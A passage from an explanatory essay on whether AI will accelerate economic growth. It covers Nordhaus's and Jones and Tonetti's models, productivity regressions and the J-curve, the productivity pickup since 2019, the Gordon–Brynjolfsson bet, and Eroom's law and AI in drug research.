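| Productivity is rising quickly in other industries, as it would if statistics missed improvements in information technology | No broad increase | Negative |

Even the two positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become large enough.

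Newer figures change these results only slightly. Studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at between 0.3 and 0.7, so the first test now looks negative. The second has improved with faster growth in output per hour since late 2019. Capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 80% around 2120. The share of income paid to computers is falling, which also counts against rapid change. Most of these data end before companies began using AI agents widely.

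### How much warning?

In Nordhaus's model, a rising capital share would provide decades of warning before a singularity. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is 1.25, this fraction is one-fifth. If capital improved by 10% a year and its quantity grew by 5%, the ratio would therefore rise by 3% a year, and capital's share would take about 57 years to go from 42% to 80%. In practice it would take somewhat less time, because investment would speed up.

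That long warning depends on technology improving at a constant rate. If capital began to improve by 50% a year, the same change would take about 16 years. If the elasticity were below one today and rose above one only when machines could do most human work, the tests could stay negative until just before the change. The tests can detect an acceleration that has already begun but provide little evidence about whether a new kind of machine will start one.

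Robin Hanson nevertheless welcomed the tests. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many other singularity models are possible and asks whether anyone can find a simple one that fits the data better.

Jones and Tonetti's model may reconcile past growth with a future explosion, although they did not design it to. They fit it to seventy years of fairly steady growth, yet it can produce an explosion with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.3. In one version, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays near 36%. So growth could explode even if two of Nordhaus's predictions, a high elasticity and a rising capital share, turned out to be false.

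The models reach different conclusions because they use different elasticities. Nordhaus considers how well capital can replace labour across the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti consider how well one task can replace another, and assume that a capable machine can completely replace a person within a task. A low elasticity between capital and labour in past data may therefore only show that machines could not do most of the work. If machines become able to do it, they can replace people even though every task remains essential.

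### Does the past rate assume the answer?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version, in which AI made output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. He considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts it will persuade anyone who thinks the last few years have changed what machines can do.

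The timing depends heavily on the assumed rate of automation. Deep Research estimates that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take about 109 years to fall to 3%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2% it would take 44 years, and at 20% it would take 9. These figures assume a constant rate. In the full model automation speeds up over time, but the starting rate still has a large effect on the date.

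The first simulation assumes that AI will leave the rate of automation unchanged, so it can't be evidence for that claim. It shows what would follow if AI resembled earlier technologies. This is a reasonable starting assumption, since the rate stayed close to 2% over seventy years that included the spread of computers, and has fallen slightly since 2000. In the software industry, however, the rate has risen substantially. The second simulation allows for faster automation, but its rate also comes from past data on an industry that still needed many people.

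Among several changes to the model, Coey suggests that AI might make research itself more productive, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2 in the idea production function, which makes each new idea considerably harder to find than the last. If AI raised φ to −1, Φ in the slower simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would eventually explode, but by the rough formula this would still take more than a century. Better research would not bring fast growth soon unless it also sped up automation.

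He also proposes adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms can produce in large numbers. This would change less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are able to do, and firms can already build more of them. How fast growth accelerates depends on how soon machines can do the remaining tasks. His suggestion about directed innovation is relevant here, because Jones and Tonetti treat research as improving machines in general, while companies have strong reasons to concentrate on whichever task is holding them back. If a shortage of electricians limited construction, for example, a robot that could wire buildings would be extremely valuable.

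The creation of new tasks could delay full automation. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways to do old work, as when ploughs and then tractors replaced digging by hand. Nordhaus describes work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which innovation keeps creating complex tasks that people do better than machines, so by the time AI had learned all the jobs of 2016, many new ones would exist. Nordhaus thinks that sufficiently intelligent machines would learn new tasks faster than people could invent them, though he calls this highly speculative.

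Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The blogger attributes almost all of the disagreement to when robots will match a typical person at general physical work. He expects this around 2030, and reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. He also argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once the remaining weak links no longer depend on human labour.

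The last point is only partly right. Replacing the final worker can matter far more than replacing the ones before. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while removing the last pilot ends the human limit altogether. But the blog predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030. Energy would then be a weak link too, and the elasticity would still determine how much an energy shortage held back everything else. Growth in that economy could be much faster, because firms can build power stations more quickly than a country can raise workers.

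The evidence for a date as early as 2030 is also indirect. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid rise in METR's time horizons and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern, although METR's tasks are mostly software work. Jones expects people to be needed for several decades in jobs such as caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. He points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a famous robot race in 2005. That is one example, and newer AI may learn physical skills faster, but it shows that the last part of a task can take machines a long time to learn after they have mastered most of it.

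Better forecasts of AI's abilities might not end the dispute over economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Two economists could agree on when AI will pass every test of office work and still expect very different growth rates, if one thinks physical work and slow-changing institutions will limit output and the other expects firms to find ways around them.

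## Whether slow productivity growth predicts more of it

The forecast of continued slow growth assumes that one slow decade tends to lead to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this on American data from 1948 to 2016 and found that growth in one decade was almost useless for predicting growth in the next.

### One decade and the next

They paired each ten-year period with the ten years that followed it, which gave 50 overlapping pairs, and fitted a straight line:

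growth over the next ten years = 1.95% + 0.086 × growth over the previous ten years

The coefficient measures how much of the differences between decades carried over, with 1 meaning all and 0 meaning none. The estimate of 0.086 is half a standard error (0.177) from zero, so chance could easily have produced it. R-squared, the share of the variation in growth that the line accounts for, is less than 1%. TFP is almost as hard to predict from its own past. The last row of the table adjusts TFP for utilisation, meaning how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines.

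| Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 0.086 | 0.177 | 0.009 |
| TFP | 0.136 | 0.158 | 0.023 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 0.158 | 0.187 | 0.030 |

The equation gives a forecast of 2.2% growth in output per hour after a decade of 2.8% growth, and 2.1% after a decade of 1.3% growth.

### How the forecasts turned out

Most of the decade after 2016 is over, so the equation can now be tested on data it was not fitted to. Based on growth of 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, it forecasts growth of about 2.1% a year, while the Congressional Budget Office expected 1.5%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the index of output per hour in private business outside farming rose from 100 in 2017 to 117.8 in 2025, or 2.1% a year. At 1.5% a year, it would have reached 112.6.

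The comparison may be unfair to the budget office. If it was forecasting productivity in the whole economy, it should have expected a lower figure than for private business alone. Gordon (2010), in *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, forecast a gap of 0.35 percentage points between the two for 2007–2027, which would account for more than half of the budget office's error.

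The equation also did no better than a forecast of the long-run average would have. Its coefficient is so small that its forecast stays close to that average, which has been 2.1% since 1947, whatever happened in the previous decade. The equation's success is still evidence against extrapolating from the slow years, but it is only one case.

Gordon's forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 2010 he expected output per hour in private business to grow by 2.05% a year until 2027. Official figures imply growth of about 1.75% a year from late 2007 to the third quarter of 2026, because growth up to 2019 was slower than even he expected. He then bet that growth would not exceed 1.8% in the 2020s, but so far it has.

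Forecasts of productivity growth are more accurate when they use a longer record, but their errors remain large. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* compared average growth over past periods of different lengths with growth in the following five years. Forecasts based on the latest year alone missed by an average of 1.25 percentage points. Using ten years of data reduced the average error to 0.87 points, and using forty years reduced it to 0.76. Even the smallest error is about half the difference between growth during the 1995–2004 boom and the slow growth that followed.

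Economists knew that another break was possible. In a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper on the "new normal" for American growth, Fernald (2016) listed another burst of productivity from information technology as an upside risk. He could not tell from past growth figures whether or when it would come.

### What the test leaves open

The fifty pairs of decades overlap so much that the data contain only about six separate pairs. For example, 1990–1999 and 1991–2000 have nine years in common. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for similarities between years in the same decade, the standard error rises to 0.284, which gives a 95% range for the coefficient of about −0.5 to 0.6. Even that range is probably too narrow, because there are so few decades.

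Growth of 1.3% is about 0.8 points below the long-run average. With a coefficient of 0.6, the forecast for the next decade would be about 0.5 points below the average, or 1.6%, which is close to what the budget office expected. The regression makes it unlikely that the whole shortfall will persist, but there is too little data to rule out that much of it will.

Short records also bias such estimates downwards. The regression compares each decade with an average that includes it, so if one decade is far above the average, the others must be below it overall. Fast decades therefore tend to be next to slow ones in the data, even when growth has no tendency to alternate.

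The history of the slowdown suggests that productivity growth can be steady for twenty years and then change abruptly. According to Chicago Booth, a business school, productivity grew by 2.7% a year in the 25 years after the Second World War and by about 1.5% a year in the two decades up to 1994. A computer boom followed, and then another slowdown. Extrapolating from recent growth would have produced a good forecast in 1960 or 1980, but a bad one in 1972, 1994 or 2004.

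None of this helps much in forecasting explosive growth. The postwar averages all lie between about 1% and 3%, so a line fitted to them contains no information about what could cause growth of 20% or how long it would last.

Because past productivity growth only weakly predicts future growth, a slow period gives little reason to expect either more slow growth or a recovery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead base their optimism on particular technologies. For example, about 2.2 million Americans worked in call centres in 2015, and if AI reduced that number by 60%, national labour productivity would rise by 1%. Spread over ten years, this would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Raising annual growth from 1.3% to 2.8% would take about fifteen gains of that size in the same decade, unless the technologies led to further inventions that also raised productivity.

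Optimistic predictions about technology also have a poor record. The same paper mentions the promise of nuclear power "too cheap to meter" and Marvin Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. The regression also doesn't refute the argument from falling research productivity, because that argument doesn't depend on extrapolating past growth.

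### Would a transformation already show?

Sceptics might also argue that current slow growth is evidence against AI being about to transform the economy, because productivity should already be rising fast if it were. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the most important technologies take the longest to affect productivity figures.

A technology can't raise national output much until there is a lot of it. Computers' share of American firms' equipment, measured at original cost, doubled over ten years to about 5% in the late 1980s, then levelled off. That was more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Computers had only just become common when Solow pointed out his puzzle in 1987.

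Firms also have to reorganise. Early electric factories kept the layout of the steam age, with one central source of power for all the machines, and only saved some money on running it. The larger gains came after managers gave each machine its own motor, which let them put machines wherever the work required and made efficient assembly lines possible. This idea took as long as thirty years to spread. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the change to the modern form of alternating current began.

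Computers followed a similar pattern inside firms. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that the productivity gains from a firm's investment in computers were small after one year and peaked after about seven. Firms that installed large planning systems usually spent several times as much on training and redesigning their work as on the hardware and software. Shopping took even longer to change. Online sales made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999, at the height of excitement about them, and were only approaching 10% almost two decades later.

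Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the age of computers with the age of electric motors and combustion engines. American productivity grew slowly for about 25 years from 1890, sped up from 1915 to 1924, slowed again until 1932, and then grew by 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. The years after 1970 look much like the first three of these stages, with 1995 corresponding to 1915. This suggests that one technology can raise growth in more than one wave.

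The comparison has already failed as a forecast. The two periods are 80 years apart, so the second wave should have started around 2013, but growth stayed slow for the rest of that decade. The acceleration after 1932 also began at the bottom of the Great Depression, so part of it may have been economic recovery. Two technologies are too few to show how long a lag normally lasts.

### The productivity J-curve

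The gains from a new technology can be delayed, and official statistics can also make productivity look worse than it is while firms prepare to use the technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Syverson (2026) gives an example of this mechanism. If a company pays its staff to build an office, statisticians count the building as output. If it pays them to redesign the company around AI, statisticians usually count the hours worked but not the new organisation, although it may be as valuable as the office. When the redesigned company later produces more, statisticians credit the extra output to productivity because they don't count the organisation as capital.

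Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of goods. Five of them then spend a year reorganising the business. When those five return to ordinary work, each of the 100 workers produces 10% more.

| Stage | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reorganising | 95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 110 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

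Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by 16%, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 10%. Some firms in an economy are always reorganising, but this need not distort measured productivity growth. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, measured TFP growth is too low when this hidden capital is growing faster than output and too high when it is growing more slowly.

Syverson reports that, for earlier technologies, productivity growth could be understated for well over a decade and the total error could exceed 10%. An error of 10% over ten years would hide about one percentage point of growth a year, enough to make a return to the 1990s boom look like continued stagnation.

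But a J-curve of that size could not hide explosive growth. At 30% a year, the economy would be 3.7 times as large after five years, and an error of 10% or even 20% would hardly matter. Sceptics are therefore right that explosive growth has not begun, though the J-curve could still be hiding a much smaller acceleration.

A reader commenting on Syverson's essay objects that electrification did not follow a smooth curve, because factories gained nothing from separate motors until they had worn out the old power system and rebuilt around a new one. On this account, productivity can stay flat and then jump once firms cross a threshold, so an early dip would not be a reliable sign of progress.

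### When a lag becomes an excuse

Syverson writes that even a long period of slow measured growth, with most firms using AI, would not show that AI is having no effect. This is a fair warning about the statistics, but optimists cannot test their theory against growth figures if they take slow growth as a sign that the gains are coming and fast growth as a sign that they have arrived.

The theory is testable if its supporters say in advance how long the lag should be and what should happen during it. For the J-curve to explain slow growth, firms must be making large hidden investments in training and in reorganising their work. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish news article, reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco saw few signs of this. If they are right, hidden investment can't explain much of the slow growth, and the better explanation is that most firms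 have hardly started adopting the technology.

If the lag explanation is right, early adopters of AI should also become more productive than similar firms that waited. If AI resembles computers, firms that made serious use of it by 2025 should see their largest gains by about 2032. Finding no such advantage by then would be strong evidence against the explanation. The explanation would also fail if people used AI in most of their working hours, firms had stopped increasing their spending on reorganisation, and measured growth still had not risen. Supporters could always propose a longer lag, but each extension after the fact would make the theory less credible.

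By this standard, it is too early to expect AI to have much effect on productivity. Realtid reports estimates that 41% of American workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at work in November 2025, but that it was used in just under 6% of working hours. If people were 30% more productive in those hours, output per hour would be 1.8% higher across all working hours. With a 14% gain, the average in a large study of customer support, it would be 0.8% higher. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly describes a minimal effect on the economy as normal while adoption is low.

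Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that the need to check AI's output limits productivity gains. Computers made it faster to find information, and people could mostly trust the result. Generative AI can make plausible mistakes, so someone with the relevant knowledge has to check its work, which uses up part of the time saved. In one randomised trial, experienced programmers took about 19% longer when they had AI tools, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and checking. That trial used tools from early 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But unlike the lag explanation, Frey's implies that gains should stay small wherever checking takes a lot of time, however many years firms have had to adapt.

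Baily, Byrne and colleagues think generative AI will probably raise the level of productivity, but they note that its effect on growth depends on how quickly that happens. A 10% gain adds about one percentage point to annual growth if it takes ten years, but about a quarter of a point if it takes forty, and few people would notice that in the figures.

### The pickup since 2019

American productivity growth has already recovered from its low point. The table combines figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, The Tribune, and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the revisions published in November 2026.

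| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Growth has returned to its postwar average but has not clearly risen above it. Even so, Syverson calculates that growth of 2.2% rather than 1.5% would make income per person 7% higher after ten years.

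The pandemic makes it hard to tell when the pickup began. Productivity grew by 4.1% in 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's what US productivity growth looked like before and during the pandemic* (2022), but later lost much of that gain. Syverson thinks most of this was an illusion, partly because the mix of people at work changed. He thinks the lasting improvement began in mid-2022.

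Short-term figures also change as better data arrive. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put annualised productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, but by September it had lowered that estimate to 1.6%. It raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

These revisions matter because people had already drawn conclusions from the early numbers. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7% and said the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026). The latest official figure for that year is 2.3%. Brynjolfsson also warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. He co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*).

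### How much of it is AI?

AI probably did not start the pickup. In a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had a small effect on total productivity growth so far. They attribute the pickup mostly to causes that were at work before generative AI spread. Syverson reaches a similar view because investment in AI was still small when growth rose. He notes that Americans were starting more businesses and changing jobs more often around then, which may have moved workers into more productive firms. He and the Federal Reserve economists still think AI could matter a great deal later.

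The economist Daniel Rock suggests that the figures may show the effects of older AI. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post by a business partner of his and Brynjolfsson's, he credits the machine learning of the 2010s and thinks generative AI is too new to appear in national statistics. His explanation would fit both the timing and the seven-year lag for computers, but it would be hard to test because firms have used machine learning inside other software for many years.

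Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, roughly estimates that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Over six and a half years, annual growth of 2.1% instead of 1.5% adds up to 3.9 points, so AI would account for about an eighth of the improvement.

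Furman thinks perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well. Most have not used it on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. He expects productivity growth to rise to about 2.5% a year as more firms learn, and rejects forecasts of 10%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. By his calculations, better technology did not cause the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025, and TFP fell in 2026.

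The San Francisco Fed's estimates are consistent with Mihov's. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that TFP adjusted for utilisation grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Frey puts this TFP growth at 0.2% for a slightly earlier 12-month period. If these figures are right, nearly all of the growth in output per hour came from extra equipment, a more skilled workforce or more intensive use of both.

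A single year of such data proves little, and under the J-curve, measured TFP is expected to be depressed while firms are investing. But if adjusted TFP is flat because firms are still building hidden capital, the rise in output per hour can't be the result of having built it, as the claim of a harvest phase implies.

CSIS attributes the pickup in productivity growth to changes in staffing after the pandemic. During the pandemic, many firms kept more staff than they needed because they expected demand to return. From 2022 they let the extra workers go or hired fewer new ones, so output per hour rose without any new technology. Compared with 2013–2019, growth in the amount of labour slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year, while output growth barely changed. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output grew by about 5% a year instead of its usual 3%. In the third quarter of 2026, hours were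 still almost flat, rising at an annual rate of 0.1%, but output grew quickly, at 3.7%. Firms can only shed surplus workers once, so this explanation will become much less plausible if productivity growth stays above 2% for several more years.

Comparing industries should help to separate these explanations, because AI would be expected to raise productivity most where people use it most. The results so far conflict:

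- CSIS tried six measures of how exposed an industry is to AI. None predicted which industries became more productive up to 2024, the last year with detailed data.
- Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, describes a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It found unusually fast growth up to mid-2025 in industries where workers said AI saved them the most time.
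- Syverson found a positive link between AI adoption and productivity gains after 2019, but chance could explain it. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, which became much more productive with little AI, though he admits that leaving out an awkward case is risky.
- *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the agency that compiles the American national accounts, found that AI raises productivity. The result was less robust when its authors changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

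The studies with later data are somewhat more favourable to AI, as one would expect if its effects were just beginning. However, innovative industries may adopt AI early and also grow quickly for other reasons. Evidence from inside firms is mixed too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no link across the economy but gains of about 30% in two uses. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

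The clearest acceleration is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) calculates that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. That is about 6 points above the sector's average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, so when weighted by employment, as in Syverson's comparison of industries, the extra growth adds about 0.1 points to the national rate. Data centres need a lot of equipment and few staff, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody elsewhere gains from using AI.

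In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office added an allowance for AI to its productivity forecast for the first time, according to CSIS. The office had lowered its forecast after a slow decade and raised it again after several faster years.

### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

Brynjolfsson has bet Gordon that productivity, measured as output per hour in private business outside farming, will grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise growth that much after a slow start. The stake is $400, but he told Marketplace (2025) that it was "more of a reputational bet".

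Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth of 2.2% a year for the first six and three-quarter years adds up to 14.9 of the roughly 18 percentage points needed to average 1.8% over ten years. Growth therefore has to average only about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. In August 2026, before the latest figures and revisions, the 14 people who had answered *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* on the forecasting site Metaculus gave him a 66% chance. That now looks low, although productivity has grown by less than 1% a year for several years at a time before, and revisions could still reduce his lead.

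A win for Brynjolfsson would count against Gordon's forecast but would be weak evidence about AI. If growth fell back to 1.5% now and stayed there, the average for the decade would still be almost 2.0%. The bet's threshold of 1.8% is also below the postwar average. The regression would have forecast growth of 2.0% to 2.1% for the 2020s from the slow growth of the 2010s alone, which is above the threshold without any allowance for AI.

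## Drugs and lifespans as a test case

National productivity figures combine many industries, so a breakthrough in one can be hard to see. Drug research allows a clearer test because it is a single field. People who expect biotechnology to transform human life cite the field's research tools, which have improved enormously since 1950. Sceptics point out that each new drug now costs far more to develop than it did then.

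### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, an investment analyst covering drug companies, and three colleagues calculated how many new drugs American regulators approved for each billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelt backwards. By 2010, after almost seven halvings, the number had fallen about a hundredfold, because research spending grew while approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year.

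In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth lists the four causes that the 2012 paper proposed. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of effective older ones, a problem the paper named "better than the Beatles". Regulators have asked for more evidence after each scandal, beginning with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Companies used to earn high returns, so they responded to difficulties by adding money and staff. They also overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass testing of chemicals would improve a drug's chances of success in people.

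In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell attributes the decline mainly to competition from old drugs. When a patent expires, the price often drops by about 90%, but the drug works as well as before. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies therefore have little reason to look for another antidepressant, and they move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. If Scannell is right, output per dollar can fall even when ideas for drugs are as easy to find as ever. Part of the decline also results from earlier success, since patients still benefit from the old drugs.

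### Did the decline stop?

Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts 46 new molecular entities and 10 new biologics in 2025. Scannell's essay described a modest improvement in drugs per dollar, but he more recently told Lubroth that the figure had been about flat since 2010. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an investor in young biotech companies, cites Scannell for the claim that drugs per dollar have kept falling, which differs from what he told Lubroth.

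Estimates of the recent rise in drug research productivity depend on how spending is measured. According to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, the industry's research spending rose by 26% between 2008 and 2019. If approvals doubled, new drugs per dollar rose by almost 60%. But the spending figure is adjusted using medical prices, which usually rise faster than other prices, so it probably understates the growth in spending. Bloom and colleagues found that new drugs per researcher fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, but only 5-fold between 1970 and 2014. New drugs per researcher therefore more than doubled from 2007 to 2014, although 2014 was an unusually good year for approvals.

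Financial measures look worse. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the average cost of developing a drug at the largest companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The expected annual return on their research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. The 2025 return would have been 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes. Many of the additional approvals are for rare diseases, so the average new drug has fewer potential patients.

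Eroom's law in its original form has probably ended. If it had continued, drugs per dollar would have fallen by about another 70% between 2010 and 2026. Even a flat line is a large change from a sixty-year decline, though it isn't yet a recovery.

### Years of life saved

Counting drugs treats a cure and a minor improvement as equal. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured progress against particular diseases by the years of life it saved:

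years saved per person = disease's share of deaths × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes 20% of deaths, each of those deaths shortens a life by 10 years, and its death rate falls by 5%. The gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years of life per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. Progress against cancer reached about this level around 1990 and then dropped to about 60 years per 1,000 people in the 2000s.

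Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by counting scientific publications about each disease and, separately, the subset that reported clinical trials. The table shows the change over the whole period.

| Disease | Publications | Years saved per publication | Trial publications | Years saved per trial publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | × 3.5 | ÷ 1.2 | × 14.1 | ÷ 4.8 |
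| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | × 5.9 | ÷ 8.2 | × 16.3 | ÷ 22.6 |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | × 5.1 | ÷ 5.3 | × 24.2 | ÷ 25.3 |

Research productivity fell in every case, but for cancer as a whole the fall is small if effort is measured by all publications. Productivity in cancer research also rose until the mid-1980s before declining. Publications are a rough measure of effort, because scientists may now split the same work into more papers. Heart disease shows most clearly that progress can stay steady while research productivity falls. Research saved lives at about the same pace throughout, but the number of trials behind that progress grew 24-fold.

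### Much better tools

NHGRI, the American government's genome research institute, has tracked the cost of reading DNA at the centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the figures, puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and $500 in 2022, a 190,000-fold fall. At the pace of Moore's law, the cost would have fallen only about 1,300-fold. It suddenly began falling much faster than that in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. But NHGRI's figures exclude the cost of interpreting the results, the step that might lead to a drug.

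Other tools improved too. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken fifty years earlier. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold made a sudden advance on a problem biologists had worked on for decades, predicting many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

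Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient. Scannell accepts that AI has made real progress on protein structure, but points out that biologists have used computers for seventy years and that drugs per dollar fell for most of that time.

### Why the tools produced so few drugs

Before testing a drug in people, researchers test it on cells and animals. Scannell and Bosley use "predictive validity" to mean how closely a test's ranking of drugs matches the ranking that patients' results would give. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. In their model, raising this correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidate drugs.

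A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose test scores and true effects in patients both follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 scores about 4.4. Multiplying the score by the correlation gives the expected effect in patients:

- With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.2 × 0.3 = 1.0.
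- With 100,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.3, it is 4.4 × 0.3 = 1.3.
- With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, it is 3.2 × 0.4 = 1.3.

A slightly better test therefore helps as much as a hundred times more testing, but most of the new tools increased the amount of testing.

Scannell and Bosley also suspect that the tests in use have become less predictive. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure worked well, so companies found good drugs and then had little reason to keep looking. That left diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the tests are poor. This would explain how output could fall while tools improved, but it is hard to check because companies rarely measure how well their tests predict results in patients. The failures in trials are at least consistent with it. Scannell told Lubroth that around 90% of projects fail in people,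 although nearly all of them presumably worked in cells or mice.

Companies also have weak incentives to develop better tests. Once early trials show that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without having paid for the test that led to it. A new molecule is easier to protect with a patent. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

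### Faster discovery, slower trials

*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a review article, reports that a drug takes about 10 to 15 years to reach the market. Suppose discovery takes 4 years and trials take 8. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 0.4 + 8 = 8.4 years, a cut of 30%. Even instant discovery would leave 8 years of trials, so trials limit how much time AI can save this way. Deloitte reports that Phase III, the final and largest trial stage, took 12% longer in 2024.

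A shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean more drugs either. The head of Formation Bio, which works on speeding up trials, says a drug company told him it already had more good candidates than it could afford to test. The Century of Biology cites a government-commissioned estimate that the three phases of trials account for about 68% of direct spending on a new drug and earlier research for only 7%, so cheaper discovery alone would save little.

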